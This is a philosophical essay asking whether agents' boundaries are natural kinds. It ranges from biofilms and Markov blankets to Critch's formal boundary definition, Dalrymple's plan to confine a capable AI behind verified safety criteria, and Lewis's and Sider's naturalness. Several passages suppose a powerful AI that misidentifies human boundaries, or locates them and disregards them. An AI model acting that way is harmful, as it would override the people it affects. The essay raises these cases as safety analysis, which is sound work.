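# Whether the boundaries of agents are natural kinds

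## What it would mean for an agent's boundary to be natural

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is divided, regardless of the interests of the people doing the grouping, and therefore supports induction and explanation. The chemical elements are the usual example. An agent boundary is whatever separates an agent from its surroundings and carries influence between them, such as a cell's membrane, an animal's skin and sense organs, or perhaps the edge of a colony. Whether agent boundaries form a natural kind is a question for metaphysics and the philosophy of science, and closely related questions arise in biology, statistics and law. Some AI safety researchers have also taken it up because they want AI systems to respect people's boundaries.

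### Where a bacterium ends

*Three faces of biofilms* (Penesyan, Paulsen and colleagues, 2021) reports estimates that 40 to 80 percent of bacteria and archaea live in biofilms. A biofilm is a mass of cells that stick to one another or to a surface, inside a matrix of proteins, sugars and DNA that the cells make. Textbooks usually present a bacterium as a single free-living cell instead.

The membrane of a *Bacillus subtilis* cell in such a film separates its chemistry from everything else, which suggests that the agent ends there. But the cells in the film divide up the work. Some swim, some produce matrix and some form spores. Water channels help distribute nutrients, and chemical signals coordinate the cells. A lone cell has to keep its interior stable in a large and changing environment, whereas cells in a film share an internal environment that the film keeps steady. Penesyan and colleagues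 describe a proposal on which the relevant boundary is therefore the edge of the film rather than the membrane of the cell. On this view, the film is an "extended organism", and the cell is part of it roughly as a liver cell is part of a person.

Biologists disagree about whether a biofilm is an evolutionary individual. Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2015), in *Rethinking evolutionary individuality*, point out that many multispecies biofilms have internal integrity, coordination among their parts and heritable adaptive traits, though they lack the reproductive bottleneck (often a single cell) through which an animal passes in each generation. Clarke, in *Levels of selection in biofilms*, defends the conservative view that natural selection acts primarily on the cells. Much of the dispute is over which feature decides the matter, so the two sides could agree about the position of every molecule and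 still disagree. If being a unit of selection and being an agent are different things, settling where selection acts might still leave open where the agent ends.

Some philosophers give a different kind of answer to the same question when it concerns a person with a pacemaker. Aas (2021), in *Vital prostheses*, asks when switching off an implanted device counts as killing and when it counts as letting die. Aas argues that, for this purpose, whether the device is a body part depends on what rights the patient has in it, and particularly on whether the patient ought to be able to give those rights up. On this view, the body extends beyond the organism and the self. *The ethics of explantation* appeals to function instead, arguing that an implant that does the work of a body part to a significant degree carries essentially the same type of right as the original part. Quigley and Ayihongbe (2018),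 in *Everyday cyborgs*, ask a related legal question, which is whether damage to an artificial limb connected to the nervous system is personal injury or property damage. If Aas is right, physically examining the pacemaker could not by itself settle whether it is a body part, because the answer depends partly on moral considerations.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that agent boundaries are natural may mean that a particular boundary, such as a membrane or a skin, would exist even if nobody had drawn it. They may instead mean that "agent boundary" names a natural kind, so that membranes and skins belong together as samples of zinc do. Or they may mean that the variables we use to describe the inside and the outside are privileged, and that other ways of describing the same facts are worse. A person can hold any one of these views and doubt the other two.

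The philosopher Barry Smith introduced the standard vocabulary for particular boundaries in 1995, building on earlier work by Lord Curzon, and *Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries* (Smith and Varzi 1997) develops it further. A bona fide boundary, such as the surface of a planet, rests on some physical discontinuity or difference in quality. A fiat boundary, such as a county line across uniform farmland, exists because people draw it. Many things have both sorts. The North Sea has bona fide boundaries at its shores, but nothing in the water marks where it becomes the Atlantic. Fiat boundaries are not illusions, and Smith and Varzi remark that people kill and die for them, but unlike a planet's surface, they depend on people for their existence.

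On this account, skin and cell membranes are bona fide boundaries. But the same paper concedes that, from the standpoint of physics, the surfaces of solid bodies are fiat boundaries, since a body is a scatter of particles and its surface resembles a smooth curve fitted to scattered data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) asks whether any bona fide boundaries then remain. One could conclude that none do, or that a boundary may be real at the scale of cells and absent at the scale of atoms, a position with serious defenders.

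Even if we grant that membranes are real, that doesn't tell us whether the cell's membrane or the biofilm's outer edge bounds the agent. Both mark physical differences, so both are bona fide boundaries. Having a bona fide boundary also doesn't make something an agent, since the moon has one and nobody considers it an agent.

So the claim about kinds needs its own support. The traditional image for it comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where someone who classifies well divides things at their joints, as a good butcher does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* uses this image to illustrate the search for natural classifications. A joint is a place where nature itself is divided, rather than one where we choose to divide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts a natural class, all zinc, with an arbitrary one that contains Trajan's column,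 the number two and Julius Caesar. Groupings such as "culinary vegetables" fall between these extremes, because they are far from arbitrary but reflect what cooks want.

The same entry lists six marks that philosophers have proposed for natural kinds, some of them contentious:

- The members share natural properties.
- The kind permits inductive inferences, so that what we learn from some members we may expect of others.
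- The kind figures in laws of nature.
- The members really form a *kind*, which white things do not, although they share a colour.
- Kinds form a hierarchy: where two overlap, one contains the other or they are identical.
- Kinds are categorically distinct, with no smooth passage between them. No atom lies between chlorine, with seventeen protons, and argon, with eighteen.

Agent boundaries meet the last of these conditions poorly. The boundaries of a sealed spore, a cell that exchanges chemicals with its neighbours, and a biofilm with a ragged edge seem to differ only by degree. Biological species have trouble with the same condition, though, and many philosophers would rather relax it than deny that species are natural kinds. The most important condition here is that natural kinds support induction. If agent boundaries are a natural kind, then finding that cells repair their membranes and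 that a breach usually harms the cell would be some evidence about skins, and perhaps about the boundaries of agents no one has yet encountered.

Every particular agent boundary could be real even if agent boundaries do not form a natural kind. Each piece of jade is a real stone, but the name covers two distinct minerals, and what a geologist learns about one need not hold for the other. "Agent boundary" may likewise cover more than one kind of thing. Conversely, members of a natural kind can lack sharp boundaries. Spiral galaxies are plausibly a natural kind, but a galaxy thins out gradually, and astronomers have some freedom in deciding where it ends. Privileged variables do not guarantee a kind either. Electric charge is as good a candidate as any for a natural quantity, but negatively charged things do not form a kind.

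### Markov blankets

Researchers who want one definition for cells, people and machines have often used the statistical notion of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one of them tells us nothing more about the other. For example, two neighbours who listen to the same weather forecast tend to carry umbrellas on the same days. If nothing else connects them, then once we know the forecast, seeing one neighbour's umbrella tells us nothing more about whether the other is carrying one.

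A Markov blanket puts this idea to work as a boundary. It is a set of variables that, once known, make the inside and the outside of a system statistically independent of each other. Write μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket. Then the condition, as *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives it, is

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

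*The Markov blankets of life* identifies the blanket of a bacillus as its cell membrane and its actin filaments, which are protein fibres. The paper further divides the blanket into sensory states and active states, and inside and outside influence each other only through these states. When the equation fails, some information passes between inside and outside without going through the boundary. The amount of this information, measured in bits, is the leakage, which is zero exactly when b is a Markov blanket.

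The definition is precise and has the advantage of not mentioning human interests, but it doesn't by itself determine where the bacterium ends. *The Markov blankets of life* allows for blankets within blankets, so the membrane of each cell and the edge of the whole film may both qualify. The definition is also hard to apply to things that move and change, such as a flame, which keeps its shape while new gas constantly replaces the old. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) observes that existing methods search for an approximate blanket in a system's stationary distribution (statistics that stay constant over time), and that such blankets are rare even in systems that have a blanket structure. The paper therefore calls for a procedure that can follow porous and short-lived boundaries as they appear and vanish.

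In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of Markov blanket: "Pearl blankets", which are tools for inference in a statistical model, and "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. The names refer to Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who coined the term "Markov blanket", and Karl Friston, the neuroscientist behind the free energy principle, a theory of how living systems keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that Pearl blankets have good empirical support but are of limited philosophical use, while Friston blankets could be more useful but require strong theoretical assumptions.

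*A Matter of Time* (2026) raises a related objection from biology. An organism produces and repairs its own membrane, whereas a Markov blanket is a statistical structure that we define relative to a model. Explaining the organism's autonomy by its blanket therefore presupposes the organization that needs explaining. A model also requires a list of variables, and the equation above can't be applied until someone decides what goes on that list. We call this decision variable choice.

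### Grue, and a boundary made of two bits

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" in the middle of the twentieth century. For some future time t, an object is grue if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. But if all emeralds are grue, the ones nobody examines before t are blue. A projectible term holds for cases not yet observed, and we take "green" to be projectible but not "grue". Goodman argued that the difference comes from our past use of the words. Most people's first reaction is that grue is gerrymandered, meaning that someone has put it together from unrelated pieces.

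The same trick works on boundaries, where we can measure its effect. Suppose we know the state of a cell's membrane, and consider one fact about each side of it. Let E be 1 if a certain toxin is present outside and 0 otherwise, and let V be 1 if a certain gene inside is active and 0 otherwise. Each has probability 0.1 of being 1. E and V are independent, so they share 0 bits of information, which means the leakage is zero and the boundary is clean.

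We can describe the inside by a different variable, W = E xor V, where "xor" (exclusive or) gives 1 when E and V differ and 0 when they are the same.

| E (outside) | V (inside) | W = E xor V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The new description loses no information, because E and W determine V (V = E xor W). But E and W are not independent. W is 1 with probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and this rises to 0.9 if we learn that the toxin is present and drops to 0.1 if we learn that it is absent.

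To put this in bits we need entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about a variable. For a variable that is 1 with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

Before we know E, our uncertainty about W is H(0.18), or about 0.68 bits. Once we know E, the only thing left to wonder about is V, and the uncertainty falls to H(0.1), about 0.47 bits. The difference, about 0.21 bits, is what E and W share. The same world has a clean boundary in one description and a leaky one in the other. (The effect depends on the probabilities. Had both bits been fair coins, W would also have been independent of E, and there would have been two clean descriptions with different insides.)

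We can define W from E and V, but we can equally define V from E and W, as W with its value flipped whenever the toxin is present. The objection that W brings the outside into the description of the inside therefore applies to V as well if we start from E and W. To prefer V, we need a reason besides the probabilities, such as that a probe within the membrane can read V without information from outside, or that adding toxin leaves the gene unchanged. For a gene and a toxin these are good reasons, and probably sufficient ones, but they rest on facts about location and causation that the equation for a Markov blanket does not contain. It is also harder to say what would play the part of the probe if the inside consisted of a person's plans or beliefs.

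### Why AI safety researchers came to care

It is hard to specify what people value in a form that an AI system could safely pursue. A person's boundary seems easier to specify, and some researchers, including Andrew Critch, have proposed that AI systems should respect such boundaries. Critch's definition of a boundary builds on the Markov blanket. If a person's boundary is natural, a system that thinks very differently from us might still find it. If the boundary depends on which variables are chosen, a system that describes the world in terms like W could detect a breach where we see none or, worse, miss one that matters to us.

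How to interpret this depends on one's view of natural divisions in general. Realists about natural properties, most famously David Lewis, hold that some properties are more natural than others regardless of what anyone thinks, so they can say that V is a better variable than W. Richard Boyd's followers look for property cluster kinds, whose typical properties occur together because of some mechanism, and would therefore give more weight to the membrane's repair than to any statistic. Conventionalists hold that our interests, language or practices, and not the world alone, settle which divisions count as kinds. Scale-relative realists, such as James Ladyman and Don Ross, hold that what exists depends on the scale, but that observers don't choose what exists at a given scale. On this view, the cell and the biofilm might both have real boundaries.

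## What proposals to protect agent boundaries assume about the world

The mathematics behind these proposals comes mostly from Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). Critch defines the boundary of a living system rather than of an agent, because many living systems are not very agentic. In outline, a living system is a part of the world whose boundary approximately separates its interior from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward. The interior and the boundary together make decisions that sustain this structure.

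Critch applies the idea widely. Chris Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, lists examples from Critch's work, including a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. Smith and Varzi would count some of these as fiat boundaries, but Critch adds that he doesn't mean arbitrary constraints or social norms. Presumably a national border qualifies only to the extent that it separates what happens on one side from what happens on the other, so a border that people and news cross freely would hardly qualify, even if every government recognised it.

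### Critch's definition

Critch represents the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the future depends on the past only through the present. The complete state of the world at time t is Wₜ, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. He knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics.

He then splits the state of the world into four parts:

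- E, the environment, is everything outside the system.
- P, the passive boundary, consists of the boundary features that the environment mainly controls. We can think of these as perceptions.
- A, the active boundary, consists of the boundary features that the interior mainly controls. We can think of these as actions.
- V is the interior itself, which Critch calls the viscera.

He assumes that this factoring loses no information, so anyone who knew V, A, P and E could reconstruct the whole world, and that nothing appears in two parts at once. For a person, light on the retina might belong to P, a hand movement to A, and a plan to V.

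The next step is to measure how well the boundary separates V from E. Write I(X; Y | Z) for conditional mutual information, the number of bits that X and Y share once we know Z. Critch defines two quantities:

Infiltration = Aggₜ I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Aggₜ I(Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

Here Agg combines the values for all times into one number, such as their average or maximum. Infiltration measures how much knowing the environment would help us predict the system's next interior state and action if we already knew the system's present interior, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction. Together they make up the boundary's leakage. The boundary is perfect when both are zero, but Critch expects real boundaries to be approximate and calls such a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

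Suppose that a toxin appears outside a cell with probability 0.1, and that a gene switches on at the next step exactly when the toxin is there. If the toxin seeps through the membrane and nothing in the cell or its boundary registers it beforehand, the infiltration at that step is H(0.1), or about 0.47 bits. If instead a receptor in the membrane has already registered the toxin and the gene responds to the receptor, we can predict what the gene will do from Pₜ, and Eₜ adds no information. The infiltration is then zero, even though the toxin controls the gene as completely as before.

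Infiltration therefore measures only influence that bypasses perception, so a lie that someone hears causes none. Only the last part of the definition could count against lies.

This last part concerns a decision rule r, which takes the system's present interior, action and perception and gives probabilities for its next interior state and action. The rule ignores the environment, although the true transition function does not. Critch measures how far r departs from the truth with a description error, which is zero exactly when r predicts the system perfectly. This error does not measure how wisely the system chooses. If some rule describes the system perfectly, then there is no infiltration.

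One of the measures of error that Critch suggests allows a more exact statement. KL divergence is the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who predicts with r instead of the true probabilities. By a standard identity,

average error of r at time t = I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ) + D(r),

where D(r) is the amount by which r falls short of the best rule that ignores the environment. D(r) is never negative, so any decision rule for a leaky system is wrong by at least the number of bits that leak in.

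A decision rule that fits the system over a period has to remain true of it, so the boundary must stay mostly intact and the system's own choices must not end the rule. An animal that walks off a cliff, for example, soon stops following any decision rule. Critch adds a matching "situation rule" for the environment, which works when exfiltration is low, and he takes survival to require that neither the system nor the environment destroy the future validity of the two rules. A lie that destroyed someone's capacity to decide would violate this condition, but one that only misled them might not, since a person can follow the same decision rule on false information.

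Critch also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. If two paramecia each open up to exchange DNA according to their own decision rules, the exchange crosses their boundaries but doesn't violate them.

### The factoring comes first

These quantities are undefined until someone chooses the maps from the state of the world to V, A, P and E. Critch assumes such maps exist and builds the rest of the definition on them. He also says the parts need not correspond to distinct or conspicuous regions of space, which leaves the choice very open.

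Even a tiny world allows a great many factorings. Suppose the world has 16 possible states and each of the four parts has two. There are 16! ways to match the states of the world with combinations of states of the parts. If we ignore differences that come only from swapping the names of a part's two states, 15! factorings remain, or about 1.3 trillion. The world and its transition function are the same in every case, but infiltration and exfiltration can vary from one factoring to another, as they did in the two-bit world of the toxin and the gene. One could try to choose a factoring by searching for those with little leakage and a self-perpetuating decision rule. That would work only if the search excluded gerrymandered boundaries, and it is far from obvious that it would.

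Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the foundations of agency, admired the definition but doubted that the features of a boundary divide cleanly into active and passive, since some may be controlled by both sides and others by neither. Critch answered that the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, could determine how much each side controls each feature. But he granted that there is a prior question of how to divide the boundary into fine-grained features. The problem of choosing variables therefore also arises within the boundary.

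The definition therefore can't by itself show that a boundary is natural, because any naturalness has to come from the factoring. This isn't a defect, since a definition of temperature doesn't specify which objects to measure either.

### What Critch claims for boundaries

Critch nevertheless makes strong claims that boundaries are natural. In Part 3a he writes that the preference for preserving them is special because it has a "(relatively) objective or intersubjectively verifiable meaning". In Part 3b, which Lakin quotes in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), Critch writes that boundaries probably "carve reality at the joints" better than preferences or utility functions do.

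The rest of that sentence limits the claim to one purpose, creating a good working relationship between humanity and AI technology. A joint in Plato's sense exists regardless of anyone's purposes. A conventionalist could agree that boundaries are the better division for this purpose, so the sentence commits Critch to less realism than the image of joints suggests. It still commits him to some realism, because if an AI is to find boundaries without our guidance, something besides our purposes must pick them out.

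Critch supports the claim by arguing that boundaries can be defined using only concepts that very different parties could share, such as mutual information and causation. Two observers can count the bits that cross a boundary and compare their results, but they can only infer a person's preferences from behaviour. Critch therefore suggests that respect for boundaries may be a "Schelling" concept, one that separate parties converge on because each expects the others to. He calls this speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to be found.

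The argument seems to me to establish less than Critch wants.

Two observers can share the concept of mutual information and still compute different amounts, because they apply it to different variables. They can check each other's calculations once they agree on the variables, but the argument does not show that they would agree.

Lakin, who prefers the word "membranes" because people confuse "boundaries" with social rules, appears to be the source of a bolder version of the claim. In a discussion of the two words, a commenter who is almost certainly Lakin wrote that membranes, unlike the rules people set for how others may treat them, are observable by all observers in a natural way, though the commenter put a question mark after "all". The contrast with personal rules is sound, since I can't create a boundary around my neighbour by announcing it. But a boundary that doesn't depend on announcements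 can still be invisible to an observer with unsuitable concepts.

Critch returned to the subject in *Acausal normalcy* (2023), an essay about values that agents might share even if they could never communicate and could only reason about one another. Lakin's compilation quotes his view that values about respecting boundaries are "probably pretty normal" in this sense. He added that he could not give a complete answer about which values qualify.

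### Dalrymple's deontic sufficiency hypothesis

David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), who later directed the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA, proposed a specific use for boundaries. His plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022) relies on a formal model of the world. People would confine a very capable AI and release only plans that provably meet certain safety criteria within the model.

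The plan needs criteria that people can write down, and the deontic sufficiency hypothesis is the conjecture that such criteria exist. "Deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of features that humans can understand, each of which assigns a number to a possible course of events. It is feasible to keep all these numbers near zero, and if they stay there, humanity very probably avoids existential catastrophe. Dalrymple was optimistic largely because of what he called recent progress by Critch and Garrabrant toward formalizing "a natural abstraction of boundaries". A natural abstraction is a summary of the world that many different minds would find useful, an idea Dalrymple learned from the researcher John Wentworth.

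Boundaries suit this role because one can try to measure violations and keep them near zero. Lakin's *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) describes one version, in which a "night watchman" AI ensures a baseline of security for its citizens and does nothing more. Lakin disagreed with having an AI minimise violations in this way, but Dalrymple commented that the post described well his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency".

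The hypothesis concerns safety, not everything people value. In an explanation of the plan excerpted in Lakin's compilation, Charbel-Raphaël and Gabin write that the system could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside the person's Markov blanket. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple agreed that designers would have to specify some things separately, such as clean air and water.

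In the same dialogue, he expected to find the boundaries mainly by having people help create the list of things that the world-model contains. Identifying the things with boundaries might then be a layer of interpretation on top of a neutral description of causes. He also considered building a concept of boundary into the system from the start, to make it more likely to represent people. Neither approach relies on an AI finding the right boundaries unaided. He thought the mathematics needed repair because Critch's definition depends on a single clock for the whole world, which he called "clearly inadequate". He preferred to order events by which ones could cause which others.

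Dalrymple has since placed his hopes elsewhere. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (January 2026), he argued that the leading language models had come to grasp a natural abstraction of goodness. Gabriel Alfour, his partner in the dialogue, replied that neither humans nor language models have discovered one. According to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), Dalrymple has left the ARIA programme and no longer accepts a premise of the Open Agency Architecture, that the world would coordinate to make everyone use AI safely. An AI model seems to have helped write those notes.

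These changes of mind are about politics and language models, not whether boundaries are natural. An interview from the same month, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad, 2026), bears on that question directly. In a discussion of which values independent minds would discover, Dalrymple expects them to agree broadly on non-coercion, but not all to agree on "one human, one vote", because of "the difficulty of identifying individuals in general". He also calls the idea that individuals don't overlap an important approximation. If independent minds can't always agree on how many individuals there are, they presumably can't always agree on where each one ends. Such disagreements may be confined to unusual cases, and a rule against coercion could then tolerate them. A commenter on the interview adds that Critch has written more recently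 about this kind of moral reasoning in *Schelling goodness*.

### Agents that move

Abram Demski, who credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat, objected that Markov blankets can't represent the boundaries of agents. He took a blanket to be a set of nodes in a network where each node is a variable and arrows show direct influence. If the network describes the world at a low physical level, each node might represent what is in a small region of space at a particular time.

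Suppose a grasshopper in this world hops left if a shadow falls on its right and hops right otherwise. After the hop, the region on the left contains the grasshopper in some possible histories and only air in others. A fixed set of nodes that includes this region will therefore enclose air in some histories, and one that excludes it will miss the grasshopper in others. The same goes for the region on the right. No fixed set contains the grasshopper and nothing else in every history, and this is true of anything whose path depends on what it meets, which includes nearly everything we would call an agent.

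Waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help, because a blanket depends on the probabilities before we learn the values of the variables. Once we know all the values, the variables are all trivially independent, and any set of nodes is a blanket. We could instead give the grasshopper its own node, wherever it is. But Demski argued that our model would then contain agents from the start, so we wouldn't need a blanket to find them.

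Wentworth replied that this concerns only "structural" blankets, which consist of nodes in a network. Independence makes sense for any random variable, and a random variable can be any function of the state of the world, such as "the temperature at the surface of the grasshopper." The value of this variable depends on what is happening on the left in some histories and on the right in others, but it is the same variable throughout.

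Wentworth then raised a difficulty for his own reply. To know which function of the world is the blanket, it seems we must already know where the agent is. Demski disagreed, since one can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He conceded that his argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Lakin lists the post under its amended title, which says that agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets "unless they're non-causal".

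The retraction is partial, because Demski still saw a drawback. Critch wants to speak of inputs and outputs, which requires causal direction, but arbitrary functions of the world may not have clear causal relations to one another. One suggestion in the discussion might work, but it would require someone to build a higher-level causal model. The model's variables would be complicated functions of the physical ones, and interventions at one level would match interventions at the other.

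The original objection mostly doesn't apply to Critch's own definition, because his V, A, P and E are functions of the whole state of the world rather than regions of space. Movement is a smaller problem for it. Read strictly, a lossless factoring allows every state of the system to occur with every state of the environment, but a grasshopper can't be where a rock is. Loosening the definition would presumably fix this.

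Finding the right function is harder than showing that one exists. We can define the surface temperature of the grasshopper only because we can recognise grasshoppers. Demski is right that this doesn't require knowing where any particular grasshopper is, but it does require a rule that would pick it out wherever it went. Wentworth's reply shows that a suitable variable can exist, but someone, or some procedure, must still find it among all the other functions of the world, most of which correspond to nothing we have a name for.

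### Four requirements

A proposal to protect people's boundaries has to get from the existence of such a variable to a system that behaves well. Lakin and Dalrymple describe the task as locating the important boundaries and then somehow protecting them. We can divide this task into four requirements: specification, agreement, stability and authority.

**Specification** means that the designers can say which boundary they mean. A cell and the biofilm around it may both have boundaries in Critch's sense, so "protect the boundary" is ambiguous. Since real boundaries always leak a little, the designers must also say how much leakage counts as a violation and how to combine it over time. If one bit gets in at a single step out of a million, the maximum infiltration is one bit and the average is a millionth of a bit. An average can therefore make a brief but serious violation, such as a stabbing,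 look negligible. A commenter on the 2024 dialogue, miyazono, asked when a fetus acquires its own boundary and how much ethanol one can feed a person before it becomes a violation. Miyazono suspected that people would have to settle some boundaries, such as those of property and municipalities, by preference.

**Agreement** requires that an AI with different concepts pick out the same boundary that we do. Otherwise, even a perfectly specified boundary might mean something else to the AI. Dalrymple had this in mind when he hoped that boundaries could specify a core safety property "relative to alien and shifting predictive ontologies", where an ontology is the set of things and quantities a system uses to describe the world. If people write the world-model's ontology themselves, this requirement is weaker, because the AI's plans have to pass a test in our terms. It still applies, because the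 AI makes those plans with its own learned concepts, and Dalrymple's 2022 plan lists finding the gaps between the AI's ontology and the human one among the relevant research problems.

The word "shifting" in that phrase concerns **stability**, the requirement that the boundary stay identifiable as the AI learns and acts. People eat, grow and replace their cells, and an AI could change them much further, for example with implants. What the AI learns about a person may be a deeper problem than these physical changes. Lakin remarks that if you could simulate someone's brain from a detailed scan, that person would no longer be sovereign from your perspective, and the abstraction of a boundary would fail.

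Whether Lakin is right depends on whose probabilities go into Critch's formulas. If they are the AI's own, every improvement in its knowledge can change the measured leakage. An AI that was certain of the whole course of history would compute zero infiltration for every boundary, including one it was breaking. If the probabilities belong to the world, as Critch's transition function suggests, the AI's knowledge does not affect them. But then the proposal needs objective chances at whatever level of description the boundary is defined, which is a substantial assumption. It also needs an AI that keeps using those chances after it has learned to predict people better by other means.

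**Authority** requires that a boundary's presence give a reason to respect it. Critch's definition appears to fit a tapeworm about as well as its human host, since both have an interior, perceptions, actions and decisions that keep them going. Dalrymple is concerned with the boundaries of moral patients (beings whose interests count morally), chiefly humans. That restriction is sensible, but it comes from ethics rather than from counting bits.

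Critch suggests that respecting boundaries helps living systems coordinate, which would give a different kind of reason to respect them, at least to parties that need one another's cooperation. He cites the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects, as an example of a powerful institution following a rule of respecting autonomy. But people wrote that rule for an institution made up of people, so it is weak evidence about what a very different mind would do. A system strong enough to ignore us could locate our boundaries exactly and still disregard them, as we disregard a tapeworm's.

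## Realism about natural properties and structure

Critch's definition requires someone to choose a factoring before it can measure anything. Realists about natural properties hold that some choices are better than others because of how the world is. Most philosophers now start from the version of this view that David Lewis gave in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983).

For Lewis, any class of things is a property, however miscellaneous, and to have the property is to belong to the class. A world with 16 possible states therefore has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 properties of states, one for each set of them. Lewis also includes merely possible things in these classes, so on his view there are infinitely many properties, and no language could name more than a tiny fraction of them.

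Because there are so many properties, sharing one means very little. Identical twins share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, and so do a twin and a teapot. Lewis remarks that properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". He therefore adds that a small minority are perfectly natural. Things that share these properties really resemble one another, and these are the properties relevant to what things can cause. Elanor Taylor, in *Naturalness*, illustrates the contrast with a neutrino, which has half a unit of spin and a tiny rest mass but also belongs to the set of neutrinos and tigers and has a name coined in 1933.

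Lewis expected physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, and mass and charge are likely examples. He left open what makes them natural. They might correspond to universals, which are repeatable entities wholly present in each thing that has them, or the difference between natural and unnatural properties might be a basic fact.

### The work that naturalness does

Lewis argued for natural properties mainly by showing how many problems they help to solve. One is how to define perfect duplicates. For Lewis, two things are perfect duplicates if and only if their parts can be paired so that corresponding parts have the same perfectly natural properties and stand in the same perfectly natural relations.

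Another problem concerns laws of nature. Lewis takes the laws to be the regularities in the system of truths about the world that best balances simplicity and information. But a system's simplicity depends on the vocabulary used to state it. For any system S, however complicated, we can introduce a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where S is true. The single axiom "everything is F" then implies all of S. S could contain every truth without making the axiom longer, and then every regularity would be a law. Lewis therefore requires the axioms to use only predicates for perfectly natural properties.

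The trick with F resembles what happened to the cell's boundary when we replaced V, the state of the gene, with W, which combines the gene with the toxin outside. The length of an axiom and the number of bits that leak both look objective, but both change with the vocabulary. In both cases, Lewis could reply that the world itself makes one vocabulary better than the others.

Naturalness may also explain why we expect unexamined emeralds to be green rather than grue, but philosophers disagree about how. The simplest proposal is that a property is projectible to the degree that it is natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* reports Brian Weatherson's worry about this proposal. Being electrically charged is presumably much more natural than being green, yet we don't seem to need fewer emeralds to be convinced that all are charged than to be convinced that all are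 green.

The same entry discusses jade, which the mineralogist Alexis Damour found to be two different minerals. Before his discovery, nobody had any reason to generalise about jade more cautiously than about turquoise, even though being jade is a less natural property than being turquoise. If naturalness governed induction directly, people ought to have been more cautious about jade because of a fact they could not have known. We may be in a similar position with agent boundaries.

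The case for natural properties rests on their role in philosophical theories, so it would weaken if something else could play that role. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* tries to show that something else can, by modifying Lewis's accounts, including his account of reference, to remove the need for perfectly natural properties.

### Measuring naturalness

Few of the properties we talk about are perfectly natural, so Lewis needs naturalness to come in degrees. He proposes that a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* gives an example in which having positive charge and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural. The property of having both might then get a score of 1, with less natural properties getting higher scores.

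This measure gives the realist a reason to prefer V to W, even though we can define each from the other using E, the presence of the toxin. Lewis's definitions have to start from physics. Suppose the shortest physical definition of V takes a million symbols and that of E takes half a million. We can then define W in about a million and a half, and unless W also has a definition as short as V's, it is less natural than V. Defining V as "E xor W" would take about two million symbols, but this doesn't make V less natural, because only the shortest definition counts.

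The assumption that there is no shortcut is plausible for a gene and a toxin. It is less clear that the numbers exist. Ted Sider objected in 1995 that properties such as green and grue may have only infinite definitions in perfectly natural terms, which would make them count as equally natural. A gene can presumably be active in indefinitely many physical arrangements, so V may have the same problem.

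The length of a definition also depends on which logical words it may use. With a symbol for "xor", the definition of W mentions E and V once each. With only "and", "or" and "not", we have to write something like "(E and not V) or (V and not E)", and the million and a half symbols become three million. W's definition is longer than V's either way, but if two definitions were closer in length, the choice of logical words could change which one is shorter.

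### From properties to structure

In *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), Sider extends naturalness to expressions of every grammatical category, including logical words. He calls what the privileged expressions capture "structure". He asks us to imagine a word "schmexists". To say that there schmexists an F is to say that some sentence of Sider's book contains a predicate that expresses being an F. Unicorns schmexist if the book mentions them, and beetles of a species it never mentions do not schmexist, however many there are. Sider holds that "schmexists" stands to "there exists" as "grue" stands to "green", and that the difference is just as objective. He also argues that at least one of "and" and "or" is structural, but that "necessarily" is not.

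Sider's view matters for boundaries because Critch's definition uses factors and probabilities as well as predicates. Someone who is a realist only about properties can say that V is better than W, but can't say that factors and probabilities describe the world better than some rival scheme. That claim makes sense on Sider's view, but a follower of Sider would still need an argument that probability, for instance, belongs to the world's structure.

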